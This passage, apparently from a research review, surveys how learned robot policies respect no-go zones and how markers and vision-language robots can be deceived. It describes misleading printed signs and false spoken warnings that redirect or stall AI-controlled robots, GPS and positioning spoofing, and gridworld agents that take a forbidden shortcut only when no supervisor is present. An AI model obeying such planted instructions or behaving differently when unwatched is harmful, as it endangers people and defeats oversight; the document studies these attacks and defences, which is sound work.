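That coverage depends on recognising the hazard, which may come from a combination of objects that are harmless separately. Lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but putting it on a windowsill next to a curtain isn't. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could judge pairs of instructions like these for the same picture. On average, the models caught 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and approved 88.1% of the safe ones. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, and additional training by the researchers improved the results considerably.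 By contrast, a robot kept out by a strip on the floor only has to recognise the strip.

The main drawback of a trained rule is that it can't be added or removed immediately. SafeVLA's training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task on eight data-centre processors, and Gao and colleagues point out that new weights need validation before release. If a pipe bursts in the kitchen, the floor will be dry long before the robot has been retrained to avoid it. Retraining can also change behaviour elsewhere, so the developer has to test the old zones as well as the new one. An instruction in words avoids the delay, but only if the model already obeys such instructions.

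The other drawback is that a developer can't look up the rule in the weights. Srivastava and Aqlan's probe, which had access to the network's internal activity, flagged all 95 runs in which the robot carried out the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which it didn't. It detected violations no better than a search of the instruction for the word "not". They recommend enforcing bans outside the instruction. *VLSA* (2025) makes the related objection to SafeVLA's approach that training alone leaves no explicit check on the robot's actions while it runs. A safety filter would supply one, but somebody would again have to specify where the boundary is.

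## Do learned policies respect boundaries they were not trained on?

Suppose a developer trains an office robot to stay out of areas that workers have taped off. In every training scene, the tape is yellow and the taped area is next to a window. After training, the robot stays out every time, but it may have learned to avoid tape, yellow things, windows, or areas that people have closed off. All of these rules fit the training data, so a perfect training record isn't enough to tell which one the policy learned.

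The rules come apart only in scenes that training never included:

| Test scene | Avoid yellow | Avoid tape | Avoid windows | Avoid what people have closed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow tape, moved away from the window | Stays out | Stays out | Enters | Stays out |
| Window, with the tape removed | Enters | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
| Red tape, away from the window | Enters | Stays out | Enters | Stays out |
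| Written "No entry" notice, no tape, away from the window | Enters | Enters | Enters | Stays out |

The last column shows the behavior the developer wants, which includes entering the area once somebody has removed the tape. This test checks for overcaution, since a robot that never moves would pass the other three. The red tape and the notice have to be far from the window, because otherwise a policy that avoids windows would pass both tests. The robot also needs a reason to enter, such as a parcel to deliver on the far side.

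Researchers have partly tested this, mostly with objects to reach rather than areas to avoid. Small policies trained from scratch often learned the equivalent of "avoid windows". A robot that uses a large pretrained model can follow a written sign without training on that sign, but the best demonstration is a single run.

### Lava that moves

An early test came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one, an agent (a program that learns which moves to make) has to get past a lake of lava by a narrow bridge. The agent trained on one layout, and in the test the bridge was one cell higher or lower. The agent's input listed the type of every cell, so it showed where the lava had moved.

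The researchers trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. In the altered world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because an agent trained on a single layout could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The agents probably learned no rule about lava, rather than a wrong one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that training on many lava layouts would have made the test much less demanding.

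Another of these worlds is closer to a no-go zone. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile, and an agent that steps on it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The designers wanted agents to always avoid the tile, but both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. A developer who penalises entries only in scenes with a particular cue, such as a supervisor or a window, risks the same result.

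Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same worlds as text to four language models from 2025, without stating the goal or the rules. In the lava world, where they put the best possible score at about 40, all four averaged below zero, from −6.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking to −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Newer models may do better. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava and walked around it in one episode. In another, it wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap and moved up while still beneath a lava tile. A policy can therefore recognise what is forbidden and still enter it by misjudging the location.

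### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated a failure that is harder to notice, because the agent stays competent. By "goal misgeneralization" they mean that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developer rewarded. They trained agents on simple video games with one regularity built in, then broke the regularity:

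| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
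| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

The cheese maze corresponds to the window in the tape example, because a place stood in for the thing that mattered. The maze with the line corresponds to the red tape. The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, only opened chests earned points, so surplus keys were worthless.

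These agents were learning what to reach, and learning what to avoid may generalise differently. The CoinRun agent still got past enemies and obstacles in the test levels. But this fits the same explanation, because training varied the obstacles but not the coin's position.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the trained agent might have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A test of whether a robot avoids taped areas needs the same kind of baseline. If the robot would have gone around an unmarked patch of floor 55 times in 100, going around a taped patch 59 times is very weak evidence that it responds to the tape.

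### How much variety is enough?

Breaking the regularity occasionally during training can help a lot. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept using the corner as a cue until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

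Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, use a formula that helps explain why a few exceptions matter. It measures how much a cue *Z* reduces uncertainty about the right action *A*, beyond everything else the policy receives, *X*:

I(A; Z | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, Z)

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits, *Z* is the tape, and *X* is the window. If the tape and window always occur together, the window alone determines whether to enter. Both terms are then zero, so using the tape wouldn't improve the policy's training score.

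Now suppose half the training scenes have a window, and in 2% of scenes the tape and the window disagree. The window then predicts the right action 98% of the time, which leaves

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

of uncertainty that only the tape can remove. If the developer repeats the exceptional scenes until they make up half of the training, the figure rises to 1 bit, the most that a choice between entering and staying out can have.

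Relevant examples won't always be enough if they make up only a few per cent of the training data. InfraVLA adds pictures from a building's ceiling cameras to OmniVLA, the navigation model that, in Szvoren and colleagues' test, kept moving when told to stop. In a simulated warehouse, the robot had to find an object that only the ceiling cameras could see. Moments when those cameras mattered made up 5.7% of the training data, and the policy succeeded in 36% of 50 runs, hardly better than the 34% of a policy without ceiling cameras. When the team repeated those moments until they made up half of the training data, the policy succeeded every time.

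Even that didn't work on another task, in which the robot had to drive around aisles that forklifts had blocked. It often crossed to another aisle although the one ahead was free. Vierling and colleagues traced this to a shortcut. Every crossing in the demonstrations began with the same slight turn, so the policy used the robot's heading as its cue. They confirmed this by combining the robot's camera image from one run with the ceiling views from another, and the predicted path followed the heading. A developer could check the tape example similarly, by pasting the tape from one picture into another.

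The remedy was to record how the robot should recover after going off course, which broke the link between a slight turn and a crossing. Training on six such recordings raised success from 77.8% to 100%. In a separate test with two blocking patterns absent from training, the policy succeeded in 6 of 18 scenarios before the recovery training and 16 afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that a learned policy can handle an arrangement it was not trained on. But these aisles were impassable, not merely forbidden, and each result comes from one training run.

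### Would red tape work?

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour over shape, which suggests that a robot trained on yellow tape would drive across red tape. Later work makes this much less certain. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and showed that changing only the random training seed could flip the preference to shape. It traced the preference to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent happened to use to detect its goal. About one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way.

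In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of the result in the earlier maze. One score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would choose more often, and this prediction was right for about 90% of the pairs held back for checking.

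A red-tape test on one robot is therefore much stronger evidence about that robot's weights than about the training method. A developer who retrains with a new seed has to repeat the test.

The order of training matters too. When Brown and Young retrained agents on a new object, preferences from the earlier training persisted. If the old and new objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new feature. If avoidance works the same way, a robot trained on yellow tape and later on yellow cones could learn to avoid yellow more strongly but learn little about cones, and it might then drive past orange cones.

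Large pretrained models can also confuse objects of the same colour. Vierling and colleagues deliberately included a red traffic cone and a red fire extinguisher among the targets for a real four-legged robot. The robot reached the extinguisher in five of eight runs and wrongly ended at the cone in the other three. Seen from the ceiling, the extinguisher was only a red disc, and few training arrangements had required the policy to distinguish it from the cone.

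### A robot that reads a road-work sign

A written notice is the hardest of the four tape tests. The clearest success so far came in November 2026 with ROAM, a system for a four-legged robot described in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026). Every ten seconds, a vision-language model lists what is in the robot's camera pictures, such as "gravel path" or "fence", and gives each item a risk from 0 to 1. A separate network locates those items in the picture, and software adds their risks to a map of the ground. Learned policies then choose the robot's path and footholds.

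The foot-placement policy trained in simulation, where the ground had randomly shaped forbidden patches and each step onto one incurred a penalty. Because the shapes were random, the policy could not rely on a landmark, such as a window, to tell where they were. It only had to learn to avoid whatever the map marks, and the vision-language model decides what to mark.

On a 1.2 km course in Zurich, the team put up a sign that warned of road work and told walkers to keep off the path. The model rated the gravel path as riskier and marked the grass as preferred, so the robot detoured over the grass. It returned to the path at another sign announcing the end of the road work. A system that planned only from the shape of the ground walked into the construction site. ViNT, a learned policy that followed stored pictures of the route, hit the barrier.

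Each system ran the course only once, which is very weak evidence of reliability. The robot also had help from a prompt with an instruction to follow any sign, and from a separate detector that paused the robot at each sign and sent the model a close-up. When the researchers removed the model's notes on earlier pictures, it soon rated the path as normal again once the sign was out of view.

The same team ran a test similar to the moved-tape test, using wooden pallets laid across grass. Without a sign, the robot walked on both. When a sign on the pallets forbade stepping there, it kept to the grass, and when the signs stood on the grass, it kept to the pallets. Since only the signs had changed, the pallets and the grass can't explain the difference. These were also single runs.

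Miki and colleagues tested sign reading more broadly on 12 photographs, measuring how much each model's risk map overlapped with the correct one. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91% and GPT-4o 79%, while the small Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored 42%. Smaller models could often read "do not step" but did not apply it to the pallet under the sign. When the team edited the instructions out of the photographs and left only words such as "danger", Gemini 3.5 Flash's overlap fell from 90% to 84%, so the model could often work out from the scene what the warning referred to. A fixed list of 55 kinds of object and surface, each with a preset value, scored 61%.

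Rules with numbers were harder to follow. The researchers told three generations of Gemini that stairs above a certain height were off limits, and showed them 27 photographs of stairs between 13 and 18 cm high. Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 correctly ruled out every staircase when the limit was 10 cm, but when it was 15 cm, both repeatedly rated stairs of 15.5 to 16 cm as low risk. A model could similarly obey "stay out of the kitchen" but fail to obey "stay two metres from the stove".

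On two long hikes in the Swiss Alps, the robot walked autonomously about 97% of the time and stayed out of private pastures. But both interventions on the longer hike, near Zermatt, happened at construction sites. At one, the vision-language model correctly rated a fence as high risk, but the network that should have located it in the image missed it, and the robot walked into the fence. At the other, the robot headed towards a cliff because the same network couldn't distinguish a new path from the rocks around it. This network caused four of the five interventions on the two hikes, and the vision-language model's judgement caused none. As with GPT-5-mini in the lava world, the main problem was locating the forbidden thing.

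### Between the warning signs

InfraVLA (September 2026) also includes a test with warning signs, but the test does not measure whether the robot obeys them. Vierling and colleagues placed two warning signs in front of a plant and told their four-legged robot to walk to the plant. The training demonstrations had included no such signs and no obstacles in front of a target. The robot passed between the signs and reached the plant. In another run, it walked around a bin to reach a cone.

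The two runs tested whether the policy had kept the obstacle avoidance it learned before the team adapted it, and both suggest that it had. The researchers call the evidence qualitative because there were only two runs. Neither run shows whether the policy can treat a sign as a prohibition. A person might read two warning signs side by side as a closed line, but if the signs had marked a wet floor, the robot would have walked onto it. A policy can therefore avoid a sign as an obstacle without the sign's message affecting its route.

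### Policies that act when they should hold still

Respecting a new boundary sometimes means not moving at all. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) tested six vision-language-action models that control a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. With an empty instruction, the arm moved in all 1,200 episodes, and five of the six models completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Two models also received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

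A likely cause is the training data. Every demonstration starts with a task and ends when the task is complete, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The policy then has no examples of standing still to copy.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which stopped none of the six models. Another was a separate check that compared the model's first proposed movements with those it would propose for an empty instruction, and blocked the arm if they were nearly the same. This check worked well for five models, but for π0.5 it also blocked 22% of proper instructions.

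For the remaining remedy, the team retrained one model with 15% of its instructions replaced by blanks, vague sentences or random letters, and with holding still as the correct response to them. Afterwards it never completed a task on blank, vague or nonsense input, though in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the arm started every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as without the extra training. The policy had learned to hold still when the input didn't look like a command, which corresponds to avoiding yellow tape, but not when there was nothing it could properly do.

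### Moving an inferred rule to another place or robot

Constraint inference, which works out a rule from people's routes, might avoid this problem because the rule is separate from the policy. Several studies have successfully transferred such rules to different robots or surroundings in simulation. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred a constraint from a four-legged "Ant" robot and applied it to a simple "Point" robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts with this constraint, but not with constraints from two rival methods. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot that had learned to keep its distance from one wall also did so along a new wall.

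In these studies, the rule transfers to a new robot, but the robot still has to train with it. *ILCL* (2025), for example, trains a new policy for every new environment in its tests. The rule's form also affects where it can be used. "Keep half a metre from walls" makes sense in any building, but a list of forbidden map cells applies only to the building it came from. In *ILCL*, every method compared receives measurements related to the true constraint. If a developer supplied "inside a taped area" as such a measurement and left out "near a window", that choice would solve most of the tape problem before any learning began.

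A learned rule can be difficult to move between robots because it covers more than the forbidden area. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, inference recovers every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid the forbidden area, not just the area itself. A careful demonstrator never enters any of those states, so nothing in the recordings distinguishes them from the forbidden area.

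The robot in the earlier example needs 0.7 m to stop from 1 m/s. It never comes within 0.7 m of a boundary while heading straight for it at that speed, so the inferred rule forbids that too. A robot with the same reaction delay but twice the braking power needs only 0.45 m. If it trains with the inferred rule, it will still leave 0.7 m, which is safe, but in a narrow aisle it might not reach a shelf that it could safely reach.

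Qadri and colleagues confirmed part of this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The inferred zone was larger for the less agile version of the car. Their conclusions about moving a rule between robots are theoretical. They suggest inferring the rule from several robots that move differently and keeping only the area forbidden in every case. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study inferred rewards instead of constraints, and build on earlier findings that such rewards carry over when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different conditions. Their method reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which conditions to demonstrate next.

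### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies systematically varied a boundary's markings by testing the same policy with yellow tape, red tape, cones and notices and counting how often it entered. The closest are Miki and colleagues' pallets and their 12 pairs of sign photographs. SafeVLA's tests changed the appearance of whole houses, not of a marker. So there is no direct measurement of how much a boundary's appearance affects whether a robot stays out.

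Such an experiment would not need to be large. By the formula for clean runs, 59 approaches without an entry would support an entry rate below 5% for one kind of marking. Testing the four scenes in the tape table would take 236 approaches per policy, or about 20 hours on a real robot at five minutes per approach. Unmarked floor would be the baseline. The random seed can change what a policy learns, so the developer should test several separately trained copies. Five copies would take 1,180 approaches in total.

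The scoring should also distinguish a robot that gets stuck from one that enters the forbidden zone. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) did this in another lava world, where running out of time was an acceptable failure and touching the lava was not. Running many tests would be feasible in simulation, as Brown and Young ran 27,600 test episodes for each of their agents.

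## How can markers and learned policies be deceived?

An attacker can hide a real boundary, so that the robot enters a forbidden zone, or create a false one, so that it stops, takes a detour or gets trapped. In one set of tests, printed signs made an AI model direct a small robotic car towards an obstacle about nine times out of ten. The simplest defences against false signs and warnings also make models ignore real ones.

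### Blocking a signal or faking it

The effect of an attack, like that of an ordinary fault, depends on whether the signal means "keep out", as most household markers do, or "carry on", as the pulses in a robot mower's wire do.

| | The signal means "keep out" | The signal means "carry on" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker blocks the signal | The robot enters | The robot stops |
| Attacker fakes the signal | The robot stops or turns away | The robot enters |

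Blocking a boundary signal is usually easier than forging one, because the attacker doesn't need to know what the signal should contain. A boundary that fails closed stops the robot when the signal is lost. This protects the zone, but it also lets anyone who can block the signal stop the robot.

A false boundary strip across a room's only door merely traps a robot vacuum until somebody finds it. But the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that other robots can collide with something or drop their load if they stall or act late.

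### What an attacker needs

| Marker | Access the attacker needs | Robots one attack can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic strip | Hands, at the boundary | Those with a magnet sensor that pass the spot |
| Infrared beacon | A place in or near the beam | Those with a receiver that pass the spot |
| Ultra-wideband location system | Radio range, or access to the site's network | From one robot to all that rely on the same server |
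| Satellite geofence | A transmitter within range | All those in range that use the signals |
| Printed code or sign | A place in the camera's view | All those that pass and can read it |

A magnet carries no information about who put it there, so a robot can't tell its owner's strip from a stranger's. An attacker has to be there in person, though, so in a private home most of the protection comes from keeping strangers out.

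In *UWB Real Time Locating Systems*, Palanca, Cremona and Gordon of the security company Nozomi Networks examined two commercial products that track location by ultra-wideband radio. A person or machine carries a tag, fixed receivers record when its pulses arrive, and a server calculates the tag's position from the arrival times. A factory can use that position to halt dangerous machinery when somebody comes close. A 2020 addition to the radio standard protects the pulses, but not the messages that carry the arrival times to the server by cable or Wi-Fi. The researchers found that an attacker who could manipulate those messages could interfere with the safety zones.

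An attacker who manipulates the data in a real-time location system (RTLS) could make a worker appear to be outside a machine's safety zone, so that the machine keeps running, or could trigger false alarms that hold up production, according to SecureLayer7's *Systems using RTLS are susceptible to MitM attacks and location manipulation*. *UWBAD* (2024) reports that jamming can also keep such a system from registering an entry into a restricted area.

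The server matters because a whole site may depend on it. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) describes a factory system with one safety controller for all its vehicles. This avoids having to update separate controllers whenever the factory layout changes, but false positions in the central system could misdirect every vehicle. The study used a kit from Sewio, which also made one of the products that Palanca and colleagues tested. CISA's *Sewio RTLS Studio*, a US government security advisory, lists several flaws in Sewio's server software. One could let an attacker who already had a high level of access stop services on the server.

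False satellite signals can affect everyone nearby. In 2016, navigation devices near the Kremlin showed their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 km away (The Moscow Times, 2016). The man who tested them speculated that the signals were aimed at drones, many of which came programmed not to operate near major airports. If he was right, the signals kept drones away from the Kremlin by shifting their estimated positions into an existing forbidden zone. Signals that shifted a drone's estimated position out of a forbidden zone would hide the zone's boundary from it.

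Drivers passing the Kremlin also saw their navigation software place them miles away. The research group C4ADS counted 9,883 spoofing operations in Russia, Crimea and Syria between February 2016 and November 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tricks GPS Signals to Hide Putin’s Location, Report Says* (2019). The Independent noted that C4ADS, too, could only speculate that one motive was to keep civilian drones away from the president. DJI later replaced blocks with warnings, which would make spoofing less effective against its drones.

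Systems that enforce the boundary from the ground can also be deceived. In Azeem and colleagues' system, a ground station determines when a drone has crossed the boundary, but it relies on the position that the drone's own receiver reports. The researchers leave resistance to spoofing for future work.

Someone forging a printed code from a fixed list can give the robot only the instructions on that list, whereas a forged sign in ordinary words can give it any instruction it can understand.

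### Why reading signs creates a new weakness

ROAM's detour around the road works showed the benefit of a robot that can follow a sign it was never trained on, but anyone can write a sign. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, distinguish attacks that corrupt sensor data from signs that a robot reads correctly but wrongly treats as orders. A better camera doesn't help against such signs. A filter for malicious language doesn't help either, because a word like "proceed" is harmless in itself. The robot would have to work out whether the person who wrote the sign has the authority to direct traffic.

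*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often misleading signs change a robot's decisions. It tested two general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5, in four roles: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, with the sign on the unsafe roof; a drone looking for a particular police car, with the sign on a decoy; a car deciding what to do in street scenes; and a small robotic car with an obstacle in front of it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The drone and street-scene tests used pictures that had not been used to design the signs.

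| | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car in street scenes | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs had much less effect on InternVL than the attack's success rates suggest, because it often gave the wrong answer without any sign. In the street scenes, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was nearly always right without a sign, and its written explanations show that it recognized the danger even when a sign was present. In one test with the robotic car, it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then took the sign to mean that moving forward was safe.

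The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it flew. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in driving examples, so passers-by might not understand a sign that a robot obeys.

To reach these rates, the researchers had to search for effective wording and colours by querying the model repeatedly, and they assumed that the attacker knew the robot's standing instructions. Signs in plain colours, such as black on white, diverted the GPT-4o drone only 26% of the time, compared with 73% after the full search. In two of the paper's examples, the car stopped for pedestrians despite a plain sign telling it to go. Both models date from 2024, and neither had special training for driving. The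 results for the robotic car come from the model's answers to photographs taken by the car's camera, not from a count of collisions.

None of the tests involved a forbidden zone. A robot with separate obstacle detection could stop before hitting an obstacle, regardless of the language model's output. Most forbidden zones have nothing solid at the boundary, so obstacle detection would not stop a robot from entering if a false sign said the zone was open.

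### Why attacks on road signs often fail on real cars

An older kind of attack hides a road sign from image-recognition software by putting a pattern on the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They tested 30 combinations of method, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations worked, both hiding stop signs from the same car model in all three tests. That is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

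One likely reason is that the researchers had to design the patterns on public models, because carmakers keep their software secret. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, where barely visible changes to digital images controlled the model they were designed for in 94% of tests, but GPT-4o in only 1%.

Wang and colleagues suggest another reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after it was gone. When the team displayed one for a second and then took it away, these cars still registered it a minute later as they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to defeat every chance the car gets to recognise it, whereas a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose the car has *n* independent chances, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. Then

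chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 50% and five chances, hiding a boundary succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. Memory would therefore protect a robot against hidden boundaries but make false ones more effective. The robot might keep avoiding a place long after the attacker had removed the fake sign.

However, memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car without memory withstood every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Wang and colleagues tested only sign-hiding attacks on real cars, and they modelled memory's effect on false signs mathematically.

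The study is reassuring about patterned stickers but is weaker evidence about no-go zones. It tested stop signs and speed-limit signs on driver-assistance systems, in bright daylight at 5 mph. By the formula for clean runs, three failed attempts on any one combination are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The findings also may not apply to signs like those in *CHAI*, which work through the meaning of their words. A phrase may transfer between models better than a pattern does, but Burbano and colleagues designed signs for each model separately, so they didn't establish this.

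### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

A false boundary can also be spoken. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short false safety warnings to the speech transcripts of a simulated home robot. They tested four vision-language models, which chose the robot's next action from a list of 25. In the worst case, the robot stopped in 98.3% of trials. The attacker didn't have to make the model break a rule, because a safe robot should stop for a warning.

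The researchers then tried to fix this by changing the robot's standing instructions. When told to trust what it heard, the robot stopped in an average of 68% of trials with the five most effective warnings. Telling it to treat all audio as unreliable cut this to 12%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings.

Counting only complete stops can make a defence look better than it is. With the distrustful instructions, one model, Qwen3-VL, stopped completely in 10% of trials instead of 84%. But false warnings interrupted its work in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging them instead of continuing the task. The warnings did not cause all of these interruptions, since the model also interrupted its work in about two-thirds of trials without any false warning.

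Removing Qwen3-VL's safety training didn't help either. Its rate of false stops rose from 13.8% to 14.5%, which suggests the weakness comes from a more general tendency to follow instructions. All these tests used text transcripts and computer-generated pictures, so they measure the model's decisions, not how well a robot would hear a warning in a noisy room.

Written words can have the same effect. In a single demonstration by Chang and colleagues, an artwork containing the word "stop" made a real robot arm refuse a legitimate request. This could happen in a home without anyone intending harm.

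### What signatures, cross-checks and maps can do

A digital signature lets a robot check who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the robot checks the code with a matching public key. If an attacker changes even one coordinate in the message, the check fails. A road agency could sign its closure notices, and a factory could sign the messages between its receivers and its location server. Europe's Galileo satellites already sign their navigation data.

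Signatures let a robot detect forged markers and signals, but not missing ones. To notice that an attacker has removed a marker or jammed a signal, the robot also needs a list of the markers it should find, or a regular message confirming that the connection works. An attacker can also copy a genuine message. A photograph of a signed no-entry code still passes the check unless the signed message includes a location and an expiry date, and the robot must know its own position to check the location. A genuine satellite signal that somebody has recorded and rebroadcast can also pass, even though it arrives late.

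The bigger drawback of authentication is that somebody has to decide who gets a key. Burbano and colleagues argue that it suits closed groups, such as the members of a household, but not public streets, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. Authentication also has to happen before the words reach the language model. When Steinberg and Gal instructed their models to obey only registered voices, false warnings still stopped the robot in 58% of trials, because the models received a transcript, which doesn't contain the voice.

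Software can cross-check a drone's reported position against its tracked motion. A drone flying at 20 m/s needs 25 minutes to cover 30 km, so the software could reject a sudden jump to Vnukovo. A shift of a few metres is harder to detect because ordinary positioning errors can be as large. For ultra-wideband beacons, *UWB-ED* (2019) describes a way to detect signals that an attacker has altered to make a distance seem longer. Such an attack is dangerous when a worker wears the beacon, because a robot could come too close while measuring a safe distance.

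The designer also has to choose what the robot does when two sources disagree. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses 5% of real boundaries and raises a false alarm at 5% of open doorways:

| Rule | Real boundaries missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor detects a boundary | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Stop only if both do | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Neither rule reduces both errors. The figures are also valid only if the sensors fail independently, which an attacker can prevent. Two satellite receivers on one drone pick up the same false signal, so they agree. Steinberg and Gal found that two different false warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated, even though both came through the same audio channel. The models apparently treated them as separate evidence.

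Checking words against the camera may help, but the evidence is weak. Steinberg and Gal report that a false warning about an overheating motor, which a camera can't check, stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, while one about a spill on the floor stopped it in 2.4%. But a false warning about a gas leak, which a camera can't check either, stopped it in only 3.8%.

A trusted map is a good defence when someone hides the sign for a permanent boundary. If the map shows a no-entry street, the car can stay out even when the sign is covered. The map is less useful for judging a sign that it doesn't show. The sign could be fake, but it could also mark a burst pipe or a fresh crime scene, and robots need signs most for temporary zones like these. Attackers could also target the map itself, and a false entry could affect a whole fleet.

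### When doubt makes a robot ignore a real sign

The remaining defence is to treat text in the scene as information about the place, not as a command. The robot would record a "no entry" sign beside a door, and a separate step would decide how to act on it. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot needs to know what a piece of text is permitted to change, as well as what it means.

Chang and colleagues compared this approach with filtering text out. They tested image-editing software driven by GPT-4o on pictures containing either misleading instructions or legitimate notices, such as a copyright warning. Without a defence, the software followed 8% of the misleading instructions and 56% of the notices. A filter that removed all embedded instructions cut both figures to zero. When one step listed the text in the picture and another judged whether it was legitimate, the software followed 1% of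 the misleading instructions and 99% of the notices.

The same study shows why a low attack rate alone isn't evidence of security. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it also followed only 4% of the legitimate notices, even though it could read the text. A robot that treated signs this way would be hard to deceive, but it would also drive past a real closure.

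The team also tried the judging step on edited street scenes. An unprotected model told to drive forward ignored a "Road Closed" sign, and in another scene it turned right because of an advertisement. With the judging step, it chose correctly both times. These were individual examples, so the much larger image-editing test is better evidence, even though copyright notices are very different from road closures.

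Judging whether a sign is legitimate takes three model calls instead of one. If each call took 1.7 seconds, the fastest average in Chae and colleagues' warehouse tests, the two extra calls would add 3.4 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 3.4 metres. When Chang and colleagues' system accepts a sign as legitimate, it follows the sign instead of the user's instruction, so a convincing fake would override that instruction.

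How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the sign asks for. Let *r* be the probability that a no-entry sign is real, *C* the cost of entering a zone that really is closed, and *D* the cost of an unnecessary detour. Obeying is the better choice when

*r* > *D* / (*C* + *D*)

If entering a forbidden zone is 100 times as bad as taking a detour, the robot should obey any no-entry sign with more than about a 1% chance of being real. For a sign that gives permission, such as "road open", trusting a fake is the worse mistake, so the robot should act on the sign only if it is about 99% likely to be real.

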